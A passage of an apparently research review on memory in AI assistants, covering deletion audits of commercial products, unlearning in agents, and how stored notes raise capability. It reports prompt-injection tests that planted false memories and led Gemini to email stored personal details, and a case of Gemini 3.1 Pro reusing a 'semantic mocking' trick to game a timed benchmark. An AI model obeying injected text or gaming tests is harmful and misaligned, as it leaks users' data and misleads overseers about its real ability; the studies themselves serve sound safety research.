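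Both studies cover the list of saved memories, not the newer background profile. That profile draws on many chats, so it makes less sense to ask which message triggered an entry. The profile may also be harder to study. Zaman and Hoque believe the data users can now export no longer includes memory entries, which would prevent outsiders from repeating either study on current accounts.

### What the assistants know beyond the memory page

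In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026, using free accounts and the default models. They left out Grok because its bot detection blocked their software, and Mistral's assistant because its daily message limit was too low. They also excluded Meta AI and Perplexity because, they report, both dropped long-term memory during the study.

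The researchers invented two people and gave each of them 83 personal details, from a favourite food to a medical condition and a credit card number. They chose unusual values so an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. They then used software to hold ordinary conversations in the products' web interfaces, for example asking for help with an email, and to mention the details in passing without asking the assistant to remember anything.

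The study distinguishes visible memory, which users can read in the settings, from internal memory, which the assistant can use but the settings don't show. Nobody outside the companies can inspect internal memory, so the researchers inferred it from the assistants' answers. They deleted all the chats, left the memory in place, and asked about each detail in new conversations. If an assistant correctly recalled a detail that the memory page didn't show, they counted that detail as internal memory.

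The table gives the results for details mentioned in ordinary conversation, with the study's percentages converted into counts. Two of Replika's figures, marked "about", come from the averages across products.

| Product | Details on the memory page, of 83 | Details found by any method, of 83 | Direct questions that revealed the detail, chats deleted | Direct questions that revealed the detail, chats and memory deleted |
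|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 67 | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 0 | 33 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Replika | 32 | about 49 | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 21 | 26 | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 0 | 28 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

ChatGPT's memory page showed only half of the details that the researchers could find. The study's headline figure is that visible memory reveals around 20% less than the assistants store. This makes ChatGPT's gap sound smaller than it was because the figure is an average across the products, in percentage points of all 83 details. A user who deleted every worrying line on the page could have missed as many details as they found.

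Claude came closest to showing everything it remembered. Its page listed 21 details, and direct questions also revealed 21, but the researchers found 26 different details in total. The page therefore omitted at least five, although Anthropic now promises that its list contains everything Claude remembers. Five is a small number, and one or two of them could have been lucky guesses. Anthropic also replaced Claude's memory system in 2026, so the result may describe the older summary.

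Gemini's page showed nothing because Google had not yet released its memory summary. Repeating the test today could give a better result for users who have the summary.

Asking the assistant what it remembers is an unreliable substitute for the page. When the researchers asked a general question of this kind, Claude gave five details, far fewer than its page listed. Gemini gave 14 and Copilot 15, which was better than an empty page but only about half of what they had stored. Wording also mattered. In one example, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked for it directly but revealed it in response to an indirect prompt, so a denial is weak evidence that the assistant no longer has the information.

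### What came back after deletion

The researchers then deleted the memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. Claude and Gemini revealed almost nothing in answer to direct questions. ChatGPT still revealed the right detail in more than a quarter of its answers. These details included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and an estrangement from the user's parents. Copilot's rate hardly changed.

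ChatGPT and Copilot did badly in this test, but a test after two days doesn't establish that deletion fails permanently. It can't show what would remain at the end of OpenAI's 30-day period. It does show that someone who deletes their history shortly before lending a laptop to a colleague may not be protected in time.

The result may also depend on which buttons the researchers used. In ChatGPT, they deleted all chats and all saved memories. They don't mention turning off "Reference chat history", so ChatGPT could have kept what it remembered from the deleted chats. That would explain the result even if neither button was faulty, but it would also mean that two buttons labelled as deleting everything left a third store in place.

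Copilot's result is harder to explain because deleting memories had barely any effect on the accounts with ordinary conversations but a large effect on another set, where the details had been supplied in pasted text with phrases such as "remember this". In that second set, direct questions revealed the detail 33.3% of the time before deletion and 1.9% afterwards. A slow or failed deletion on some accounts could produce this pattern, but two invented people are too few to show how common the problem is.

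The low figures for Claude and Gemini also need careful interpretation. Another language model judged whether each answer revealed the detail, and it was right 99% of the time on a sample that people had checked. A 1% error rate could produce Claude's 0.6% without any real memory. After the accounts with pasted text, direct questions revealed 5.0% of the details in Claude and 7.9% in Gemini, which are harder to attribute to judging errors. Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five products leaked information after deletion. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika, but much weaker for Claude and Gemini.

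The researchers did not ask the same questions in accounts that had never received the details, which would have shown how often each product guessed correctly. A correct guess is unlikely for a rare disease, but more likely for a person's gender or whether they drink alcohol. In Gemini, unlike the other products, the button for deleting all memories was unavailable, so the researchers deleted only its saved activity.

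### Why a deleted fact survives in other records

The companies don't publish enough about their systems to show where ChatGPT or Copilot found the deleted details. In laboratory experiments, researchers can trace such failures because they control every record. The experiments below used research systems, not the memory of any commercial assistant, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often the products fail.

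The simplest case is a summary that remains after its source message is deleted. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AfterDeleteBench* using invented secret codes and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They deleted each message but kept its summary, and for each secret they also ran a matching agent that had never received it. After deletion, one direct question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. The matching agents never produced it, so the recovered secrets must have come from the deleted messages through the summaries.

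The code was certain to survive deletion in this test because the researchers' summary joined the old records word for word. The result therefore measures how readily a model repeats a leftover copy, not how often a real summary would contain one. In a further experiment, the researchers removed every complete copy of the code but left its three parts in separate records, together with a public rule for joining them. Three small open models then rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search of the memory for the code would have found nothing.

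Agents that work on long tasks have even more places to keep a fact. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in the middle of a session. An agent might read a user's home address, use it in an answer, mention it in a summary and include it in a plan to book a nearby appointment. The software also caches the model's intermediate calculations so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each reply. The address affects the answer, summary, plan and cache, and they all stay the same when the original memory is deleted.

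In 280 test sessions, the agents still revealed the information after deletion in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of task. The rates were identical when the researchers deleted nothing. The session was still open, so the model could still read the earlier text. A user who deletes a memory and starts a new ChatGPT conversation gets a new context window, so the finding applies more directly to agents that run for days and to summaries passed from one session to the next.

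Telling the agent to forget worked better at first. In tasks based on remembered facts, the leak rate fell from 86% to 38%. But when the researchers tried six different questions, including one about what the agent had been told to forget, at least one always revealed the information. The instruction made the agent less likely to mention the information but didn't remove it from the agent's context.

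A deleted preference can also affect what an agent does without the agent mentioning it. Yao and colleagues had agents choose between two similar providers after a user had withdrawn an earlier preference against one of them. An agent that had never learned of the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. An agent that had learned of it still avoided the provider every time after the memory record was deleted, and never mentioned the reason. A user who only asked "do you remember my preference?" would not discover this influence. The audits of commercial products would probably miss it too, since they look for details in the assistant's answers.

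### How a system could remove the copies, and at what cost

Yao and colleagues define successful forgetting by comparison with an imaginary twin. After the deletion, the agent should behave as if it had never received the information. One way to achieve this is to start the whole session again without it. Their cheaper method goes back to the last point before the information arrived and replays only what came afterwards. If a session has $T$ steps and the information entered at step $\tau$, the number of steps to replay is

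$$T - \tau + 1.$$

In a 20-step session, a fact that arrived at step 15 requires repairing six steps, but one that arrived at step 2 requires repairing 19, so the method saves almost nothing.

In the main test, the replay left no detectable leak of the deleted fact. It required an average of 133 tokens (pieces of text) of new computation, compared with 1,235 for starting again. Half of the later steps in these sessions had nothing to do with the deleted fact, and the system had information identifying them. With an ordinary cache that kept the unaffected beginning of the session, starting again took only 202 tokens, so the replay saved about a third of the computation compared with existing technology.

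The system also has to track which records were derived from which others. In the experiments, the software labelled every summary, plan and answer with its sources when it created them. Saleh and colleagues had similarly complete labels, and when they removed every summary that depended on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining records, the secret never came back. Neither experiment shows what would happen if labels were missing, and a product that has written summaries for two years without labels can't easily add them later.

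Deleting every affected record without rebuilding anything is simpler, but it removes too much. Yao and colleagues tried this and found no leaks, but the agents' later actions differed from those of agents that had never received the information. This was because useful summaries and plans had disappeared too. The problem would be worse for a profile based on many chats. If ChatGPT's description of a user draws on 300 conversations and the user deletes one, removing the whole description would also erase what ChatGPT learned from the other 299.

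Rebuilding the profile would keep that information, but the product might have to repeat a lot of work. If the deleted chat was from March and each later version of the profile built on the previous one, every version since March could contain traces of it. Anthropic's older daily summary for Claude came close to such a rebuild.

Repairing the memory can't undo every effect. The replay method can't recall an email the agent has already sent. It also doesn't account for what the user would have said in later messages if the agent had known less.

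### When nothing states the secret but the answer is still there

Even if a system could trace every copy of a deleted fact, someone might still be able to infer the fact from unrelated messages. For example, a user might ask an assistant to forget that she is pregnant, but her other chats mention a prenatal vitamin, a cot that has to fit in the spare room and a colleague who will cover for her from May. Tracing copies would not remove these details, because none of them came from the deleted message.

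Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *MEMCUT*. They designed 456 secrets and hid the evidence for them in 15 long conversations, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life. No single piece of evidence revealed a secret, but a model given all the pieces could identify 96% to 99% of the secrets. For each secret, the researchers marked every combination of messages that was just enough to reveal it.

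Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret, $X$ the messages that the system deletes, and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of revealing combinations. The deletion succeeds if

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The system has to delete the statement itself and at least one message from every combination, but not all the related messages. On average, a secret had about 16 such combinations, but three well-chosen deletions broke them all, and no secret needed more than five.

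The researchers tested five memory designs with four language models. After the system deleted only the messages that stated the secret, a model that received all the surviving evidence still identified it in 85% to 99% of cases. They then let a model delete ten more messages, chosen from 20 that the memory's own search had found. The model still identified the secret in 39% to 76% of cases, although ten deletions should have been enough. The main weakness was the search, which often missed evidence worded differently from the deletion request. In a smaller test, letting the model choose its ten deletions from a wider range of messages worked better than deleting all 20 original candidates.

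These figures describe a worst case, because the researchers gave the model the right evidence, which an ordinary user or assistant would first have to find. When the assistant relied on its own search in the simplest memory design, it identified about 8% to 11% of the secrets after the ten deletions. A provider that tests deletion by asking the assistant a question will see the lower figure, but a better search tool, or an investigator with a copy of the data, could later recover much more.

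Whether an assistant should delete this evidence is also debatable. The pregnant user may still need the cot's measurements. Someone who asks ChatGPT to forget a diagnosis has not clearly asked it to delete every mention of a pharmacy visit, and doing so might remove records the user values. The assistant could show the related messages and let the user choose which to delete, but it would then have to collect all the clues to the secret in one place.

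### Memories that come from someone else's text

Text in a web page or an email can lead an assistant to save something the user never said, either by accident or through prompt injection. Earlier research cited by Jarin and colleagues has shown that attackers can use prompt injection to plant false memories in experimental agents. A planted memory can do more lasting harm than a misleading web page, because the assistant may use it in conversations long after the user has closed the page.

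Jarin and colleagues tested a harmless version on the commercial products. They pasted in text about the account holder that contained phrases such as "remember this", and asked for an ordinary task such as a summary. Out of 83 details, the number stored rose from 33 to 54 in Copilot, from 26 to 39 in Claude, from 28 to 37 in Gemini, and from 67 to 70 in ChatGPT. Claude had stored no identifying details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from ordinary conversation, but it stored half of them from the pasted text. The products evidently had trouble distinguishing a user's instruction from the same words in a document.

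The review page would have helped some users notice the planted details. It showed 29 of the 39 details in Claude, 33 of 54 in Copilot and 38 of 70 in ChatGPT, but none in Gemini. Even when the page shows a planted detail, the user has to recognise it as false. "Prefers to book through a particular travel site" looks much like any other preference, and few people remember everything they have told an assistant. A notice when the detail is saved would make it easier to judge, because the user would still have the document in front of them. ChatGPT has such a notice, but it did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried it themselves.

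Text from outside sources can also make an assistant reveal memories. In a further test, Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails and used prompts that could reach it through seemingly harmless content. In 31.9% of the tests, an email arrived containing the targeted detail, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. Over repeated attempts, 59 of the 83 details reached the recipient at least once, including a home address and a family estrangement. Gemini protected identifying numbers much better than personal history. The researchers could not compare the other products because they did not send emails on their own in these tests.

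Finding and deleting a planted memory may not undo its effects. Yao and colleagues point out that security software often flags malicious text only after an agent has read it and used it in a summary or plan. If the user or the company then deletes only the original text, the agent can still follow that summary or plan.

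## How much capability can stored memory add?

A good stored note can help an assistant succeed at a task it used to fail, though acting on a false note can lead it to make mistakes for months. How much a note helps depends largely on whether it describes the user or explains how to do a task.

### Knowing the user and knowing the task

Notes about the user help an assistant tailor its answers to that person. OpenAI's scores for recall and preferences measure this kind of gain. The underwater photographer in OpenAI's example could get the same shopping advice without memory by listing their equipment in the question.

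Stored memory can still greatly raise a model's test score without making the model more skilled. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about a user's long chat history. On one benchmark, LongMemEval, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6% of the questions correctly with no history and 90.0% when it could search the raw chats, because the chats supplied the information it had lacked.

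The researchers also tested 11 systems that turn chats into notes, and on this benchmark all 11 did worse than searching the raw chats. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the best two scored 84.0% and the worst 63.0%. Some systems lost details while writing the notes, and some scattered a fact across several notes, which made it harder to find. On a benchmark with more complex questions, two systems beat the raw search by three or four points. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini's own memory systems were not among the 11, but the result suggests that chat search could recall facts about a user at least as well as a profile compiled from the chats.

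A note about a method can add more capability than a note about the user. A model may fail to export records from the accounting software without the stored steps, even if it has detailed notes about the user. Some notes are both facts and parts of a method. For example, a team's definition of its metrics describes the team and is also needed to write the quarterly review.

### How a note leads to a better result

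*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory built for agents that browse websites and repair software. For example, an agent might have to find a customer's first order in an online shop.

1. The agent attempts the task with an empty store. It opens the order history, reads only the first page and gives the wrong date.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
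3. The system writes a short note with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. A success yields a strategy to repeat, and a failure yields a mistake to avoid. Here the note might tell the agent to check every page of a list before answering.
4. When a new task arrives, the system looks for the most similar past tasks and copies their notes into the model's instructions.
5. The agent works on the new task with the note in view, and this attempt produces further notes.

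Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a similar loop with two equations:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the task, $M_i$ is the store and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the model's answer at step $i$. Gen produces the answer using the store, and Cur then updates the store based on that answer. The same model can do both with different instructions. Everything the system has learned by the hundredth task is in $M_{100}$.

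Stored notes can help even when nobody marks the agent's work. The automated judge that Ouyang and colleagues used was right about only 72.7% of attempts at the shopping tasks. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate barely changed, although a perfect judge gave the best result. Notes from failed attempts also helped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with notes from apparent successes only, and 49.7% with notes from failures as well.

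### Memory, better instructions or more attempts?

Agents given memory often also get longer instructions and more computing time, either of which could raise their scores. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing an agent with itself after a memory reset. The agent can also be compared with versions given its whole history, a plain search of a fixed collection, or the same amount of computation without memory.

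The table shows some results from experiments that included such a control. The first four rows show results for the better of two memory designs.

| Test | Model | No memory | Control, also without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (Suzgun and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 10% | 19% with longer instructions | 99% |
| Game of 24 (Suzgun and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 10% with longer instructions | 14% |
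| AIME 2024, school mathematics (Suzgun and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% with longer instructions | 50.0% |
| AIME 2020–24, school mathematics (Suzgun and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% with longer instructions | 24.8% |
| Tasks in an online shop (Ouyang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 42.2% with the best of five attempts | 49.7% in one attempt |

The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24. Early in the series of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tried every combination. The system stored the program, and GPT-4o reused it for later puzzles. The control run had the same instructions, including how to run Python, but an empty memory, so longer instructions explain little of the gain. GPT-4o solved only 6% of the puzzles when the system pasted similar old answers into the prompt without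 a curated note.

GPT-4o could already write this program without help, but it did so only occasionally until memory led it to do so every time. A tester who had asked it to solve the puzzles with a program would probably have found the ability without any memory. This matters for an inability argument because careful testing before release should uncover hidden abilities like this one. The puzzles were also ideal for reuse, since one method solves them all.

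Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but gained almost nothing, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never stored a useful program.

GPT-4o's mathematics score rose from 9.8% to 24.8% with memory, but better instructions account for more than 14 of those 15 points. Without the control, the whole gain would appear to come from memory. Memory seems to have helped Claude more on the 2024 exam, which has 30 questions. Claude solved 7 with the plain prompt, 11 with the longer instructions and 15 with memory. A majority vote over three answers to the plain prompt did not raise its score. The four extra questions Claude solved with memory, compared with the longer instructions, are too few to measure the size of the effect well.

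In the online shop, a single attempt with memory did better than the best of five attempts without it. Across all the website tasks, memory raised success from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test of software repairs, the gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro was smaller, from 54.0% to 57.4%. Most of the website tasks each take place within one site, so a note about how that site works can often be useful. On tasks that cross several sites, success with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 10.3% to 13.8%, which would be a gain of one task if the set had 29 tasks, as the percentages suggest.

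Anthropic's memory tool lets an agent built by a developer keep notes in files. Anthropic reported that, on an internal test of complex searches, combining the tool with context editing, which clears old search results out of the context window, improved performance by 39%, compared with 29% for context editing alone. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, the notes improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone. That is a useful gain, but it may come from notes that helped the agent keep track of one long search, so it isn't evidence that lessons from one task improved the next.

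### Newer models on AI research tasks

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models in June and July 2026. The tasks came from AI research and development, such as making a program run faster or improving a small model, and each had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. A score between 0 and 1 compared the result with the starting version and an expert's solution.

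Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task, then attempted other tasks of the same type with that file. The average score over 19 such tasks changed as follows for five of the models.

| Model | Change with lessons |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest score without notes, and much of its gain came from avoiding scores of zero. Thirteen of its 57 runs scored zero without the notes, and none did with them. The notes included reminders to check the constraints, verify results and undo changes that made things worse. Opus 4.7, the strongest model overall, gained nothing on average, although its best run out of three improved by 0.038.

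Chance may have inflated these gains. The researchers chose tasks on which every model's earlier runs had left room to improve, then used the same runs as the baseline. A model that had been unlucky in those runs would probably have done better on a second try even without notes. Fresh runs without notes would have shown how much of the gain came from chance.

Another part of the study avoids the problem. The researchers took runs at about the halfway point and kept the program the agent had written so far. They then had the agent continue either with everything it had learned or with its context, notes and even code comments erased. Remembering what it had tried improved the next version of the program for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Weaker models generally relied more on their notes, while Opus could often find a good next step without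 them.

How the notes are written also matters. For the three models that Li and colleagues tested both ways, a short file of lessons worked better than access to all the files from the earlier task. Suzgun and colleagues similarly found that Claude solved 50.0% of the 2024 mathematics questions with curated notes but 26.7% with its full history pasted in. This is the reverse of what He and colleagues found for facts about a user. Answering a question about a fact usually requires the exact passage, whereas a new task requires the part of an old method that still applies.

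### Notes from experts and notes from the model

Many coding agents can load skills, which are folders of instructions, reference material and scripts for a particular kind of job. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much they help. Skills curated by people raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in three setups using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the same agents wrote their own skills before starting, their pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

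These agents wrote their instructions before attempting the tasks, so they had no experience to record. A model that doesn't know how to do something can't fix that by writing itself a guide. But skills can improve with repeated work. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic skill and optimises it automatically. With this method, the agent passed 60.7% of the SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% with skills curated by people, 45.5% with no skill and 42.9% with skills it had written itself.

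Part of the measured benefit of curated skills may come from the benchmark itself. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) examined the benchmark's code and 7,554 published runs. It confirmed that the results of two tasks depended on how the grader worked, and found a gap in the benchmark's definition of a third. Skills raised the pass rate on these three tasks by an average of 74.6 percentage points, compared with 18.7 over the full set. On such tasks, a skill may help because it gives the agent the grader's requirements. One setup also loaded 48 built-in skills in most runs, so those agents had far more guidance available than the benchmark's own skills provided.

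Even allowing for these problems, the figures suggest that good notes from people can add a lot. A specialist who explains a difficult procedure to a consumer assistant over several evenings gives it much the same material as someone who writes a skill, provided that the product saves the explanation in enough detail.

### When memory makes an agent worse

Storing more can lower performance, because agents tend to copy stored outputs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a stored task resembles the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake, and the system may then save the repeated mistake as another example.

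One study included an agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. The researchers gave this agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, 2,392 questions and varied what it kept in memory.

| What the agent kept | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 starting examples | 16.89% | 100 |
| Every attempt | 13.04% | 2,411 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.35% | 1,881 |
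| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.86% | 1,012 |
| Attempts that matched, minus little-used and unhelpful records | 42.88% | 248 |

Saving everything to memory produced worse results than adding nothing new. A driving agent showed the same pattern, with a success rate of 40.53% with a fixed memory and 32.48% when it saved every attempt.

In the last row of the table, the agent did better with a quarter of the records. The system removed a record if the agent had rarely retrieved it in the recent past, or if it had a poor history. To judge the history of record $i$, let $f_i$ be the number of times the agent has retrieved it and $u_{i,m}$ the quality of the agent's work on the $m$-th of those occasions. Once $f_i$ exceeds a minimum, the system deletes the record if

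$$\frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i} u_{i,m} \le \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold that the designers choose. A record can therefore go even if it is correct, because the test is whether it has helped with other tasks. Deletion doesn't always make an assistant less capable, and a user who clears out wrong or outdated notes may improve it.

Selective deletion needs a good judge of the agent's answers. The judge used for the last two rows compared each answer with the correct one. A commercial assistant usually can't do that, although a user's corrections may partly substitute for the correct answer. When a language model was the judge, deleting records based on their history cut the accuracy of a third agent, which detects network attacks, from 60.67% to 53.08%.

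This seems to conflict with the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that errors by the judge made little difference. The form of the notes may explain the discrepancy. Ouyang and colleagues' system stores general advice, which a model can ignore when it doesn't fit. Xiong and colleagues stored complete examples, which the agent was more likely to copy, errors included.

A correct note can also become wrong later. If a company redesigns its accounting software in June, an assistant may still have the export steps from March. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on such changes, as well as on deleted and corrected sources. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected summaries, stored results and procedures remained available to the agent. In one set of tasks, about 90% remained available after a change to a tool's interface. The researchers estimated the effect on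 the agent's work with a formula rather than measuring how often the agent failed, so the practical harm is uncertain. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence if it matches the agent's search better.

Sometimes an agent applies an accurate note in the wrong place. In the study by Li and colleagues, Opus 4.7 had learned on one task to store results for reuse. It then spent six rounds applying this to data with hardly any repeats, where the extra bookkeeping only slowed the program.

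Gemini 3.1 Pro carried over a way of cheating. Its notes recommended a technique it called "semantic mocking" for other tasks. On a task to speed up a standard calculation, its program computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.620, but the calculation was no faster. Memory can therefore preserve a way of cheating a test as easily as a way of doing the work, so a higher score with memory is weak evidence of capability until someone has checked how the agent got it.

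### Which products can hold a method

Any store that holds text can hold a list of steps. The products differ in who writes the steps and whether the assistant can run them as code. The table includes stores from earlier sections. The ChatGPT and Gemini details come from OpenAI and Google pages dated October or November 2026, and Anthropic's pages are undated.

| Store | Who writes the method | What the provider documents |
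|---|---|---|
| Consumer memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | The assistant, from conversations | Mainly facts, preferences and projects; Anthropic also describes metric definitions that Cowork reuses |
| Files in ChatGPT's Library and projects | The user or ChatGPT | Files remain available for later chats |
| Custom assistants: GPTs and Gems | The user who sets them up | Versions of the assistant for particular jobs; GPTs can include reference files |
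| Gemini's task files | Gemini, while working | Saved text and code that help with later tasks |
| Gemini's skills | The user | Instructions that Gemini can draw on |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | The agent | Two memory systems that last across sessions |
| Anthropic's memory tool for developers | The agent | Files that Claude can create, read, update and delete |
| Memory for Claude Managed Agents | The agents | Files that last across sessions; agents share what they learn |

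Anthropic's developer products are the most explicit about learning from work. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes files that persist between sessions and let Claude build up knowledge without keeping it all in the context window. Anthropic also says Claude Code has two complementary systems for remembering things between sessions.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promises developers that their agents can "learn from every session" and share what they learn. The memory appears to an agent as ordinary files, so the agent can work on its notes with the same command-line and coding tools it uses for other tasks. Sharing can also make experience build up faster. If 50 agents work for the same company and one finds a way around a difficult step, the other 49 could start their next task with the solution.

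Consumer memory can hold a procedure too, but probably less reliably. A background profile might record that a user exports their accounts every month but omit the order of the steps. He et al. found similar losses when they traced individual facts through research systems. One system preserved 79.6% of the facts in full and another 72.6%. Losing one detail about someone's hobbies rarely matters, but a procedure with a missing step may not work. Chat search avoids this by retrieving the original conversation.

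None of the experiments in this section measured how much memory in consumer assistants adds to a dangerous capability. The closest were the AI research tasks of Li and colleagues and the cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, both of which used coding agents. Their results provide little evidence of how much an assistant's memory of a year of chats would help someone trying to build a weapon.

In the experiments, notes helped most when similar tasks kept coming up and the agent could quickly find out whether an attempt had worked, which gives some idea of where to look first for added capability. Breaking into computer systems can meet both conditions, because many systems run the same software and a failed attempt often produces an error message within seconds. Feedback from work with a pathogen is slower and comes from a laboratory that the assistant can't observe. The assistant would learn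 what had worked only if the user described the results in a chat that the product remembered.

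## Do privacy controls limit the capability an assistant can accumulate?

A privacy control works if it keeps information about the user out of places where the user doesn't want it. A limit on accumulated capability has to stop an assistant from getting better at a task through stored notes, even when the user wants it to improve, so the two aims can conflict. A user may want an assistant to forget a mistaken diagnosis but remember a method the user taught it, whether for exporting records from difficult accounting software or for getting past a company's login page.

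A setting has to pass four tests before it counts as a real limit on capability.

Deleting copies of a method may not limit what an assistant can do if one copy remains in any store it can read. For example, if a user empties Claude's memory but leaves chat search on, Claude can still find the conversation with the export steps.

Privacy settings serve the user, so it makes sense that the user can reverse them. But a limit on capability gives no protection against a user who wants that capability unless someone other than the user can enforce it.

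How much a privacy control limits an assistant's capability depends partly on whether it acts before much has built up. If a memory store is cleared after two years, the assistant could use its contents throughout that time.

Users see a switch and perhaps a list of entries, but these don't show whether a privacy control has removed a capability the assistant accumulated. A developer who relies on the control in a safety argument needs evidence that the capability is gone, and an outside reviewer needs a way to check that evidence.

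### Seven controls against the four tests

The table shows the results of applying the tests to the controls from earlier sections. OpenAI's pages date from October and November 2026. Google's privacy notice dates from 13 October 2026, with explanations updated on 26 October. Anthropic's pages are undated.

| Control | Covers every store? | Enforceable by someone else? | Acts early? | Verifiable? |
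|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised private chat | Almost; Claude still reads profile preferences | No, the user picks it for each chat | Yes, unless the user saves the chat | Partly; anyone can open one and test it |
| Memory off | No; old chats and files stay | Sometimes, by a parent or employer | Only if it is off from the start | Weakly, by asking the assistant questions |
| Reset | No; old chats and files stay | Only through an administrator's shut-off | No, it follows the build-up | Partly; the list is empty, but other stores may not be |
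| Single deletions | No, they remove one copy at a time | Rarely | No | Weakly; the entry disappears, but copies may remain |
| Automatic expiry | Depends on the product; Gemini's misses instructions and task files | Yes on work accounts; personal users can turn it off | After 3, 18 or 36 months in Gemini | Mainly by the provider or administrator |
| Project separation | No; it limits where notes travel | Partly; the user decides which work goes where | Between projects, but not within one | Partly, by asking in one project about another |
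| Administrator shut-off | No; skills and files have their own controls | Yes | Yes, if memory is off from the start | Partly; Anthropic logs the switch |

No control passes all four tests. ChatGPT's Unpersonalized chat has the best coverage. OpenAI excludes memory, custom instructions and plugins from it, so the assistant can't use a method stored in any of them during the chat. But nobody can make a personal user open such a chat, and the assistant regains access to everything in the next ordinary conversation.

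Employees cannot reverse an administrator's shut-off, but it covers only the memory feature. An employer can cover more by combining controls. According to Anthropic, Claude can't search past chats in an Enterprise organisation that manages its own encryption keys, because the content is encrypted. If the owner also leaves memory off, Claude can use neither saved topics nor old chats, whatever the employee wants. This is much firmer than a setting the employee can change, though the organisation loses two useful features. It also probably chose to manage its own keys for confidentiality, not to limit what Claude could learn to do.

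Project separation limits how far a method can spread, which would help if an assistant learned something risky in one project. But it doesn't limit how much builds up inside the project, and sharing the project can speed up the buildup. OpenAI gives everyone in a shared project the same files, instructions and conversation history. If five colleagues each work out two procedures a day there, ChatGPT can draw on ten new ones each day, and someone who joins later starts with all of them.

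How much a person can verify depends on their role. On Gemini work accounts, the administrator controls the activity settings, and Google warns employees that they may not be able to see how long it keeps their chats. On eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, the employer can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance interface, even if the workspace sets a different retention period. An employer could notice someone developing a harmful method across these chats, but the records would show only what the person asked, not everything ChatGPT could do.

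### Stored methods have their own controls

In ChatGPT's workplace versions, the feature best suited to storing methods is skills, which are separate from memory. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes skills as reusable workflows that can contain instructions, examples and code. ChatGPT can use an installed skill automatically when it seems helpful, and users can create one by asking for it in a chat. An afternoon's work on the accounting export could become a skill with a working script, while memory might keep only a note that the user exports their accounts.

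Administrators have separate permissions for creating, uploading, sharing, publishing and installing skills. OpenAI does not list turning Memory off as a way to disable skills, so an administrator who turns it off should also check the skills permissions. An Unpersonalized chat probably excludes at least some skills, because it excludes plugins, which can include skills.

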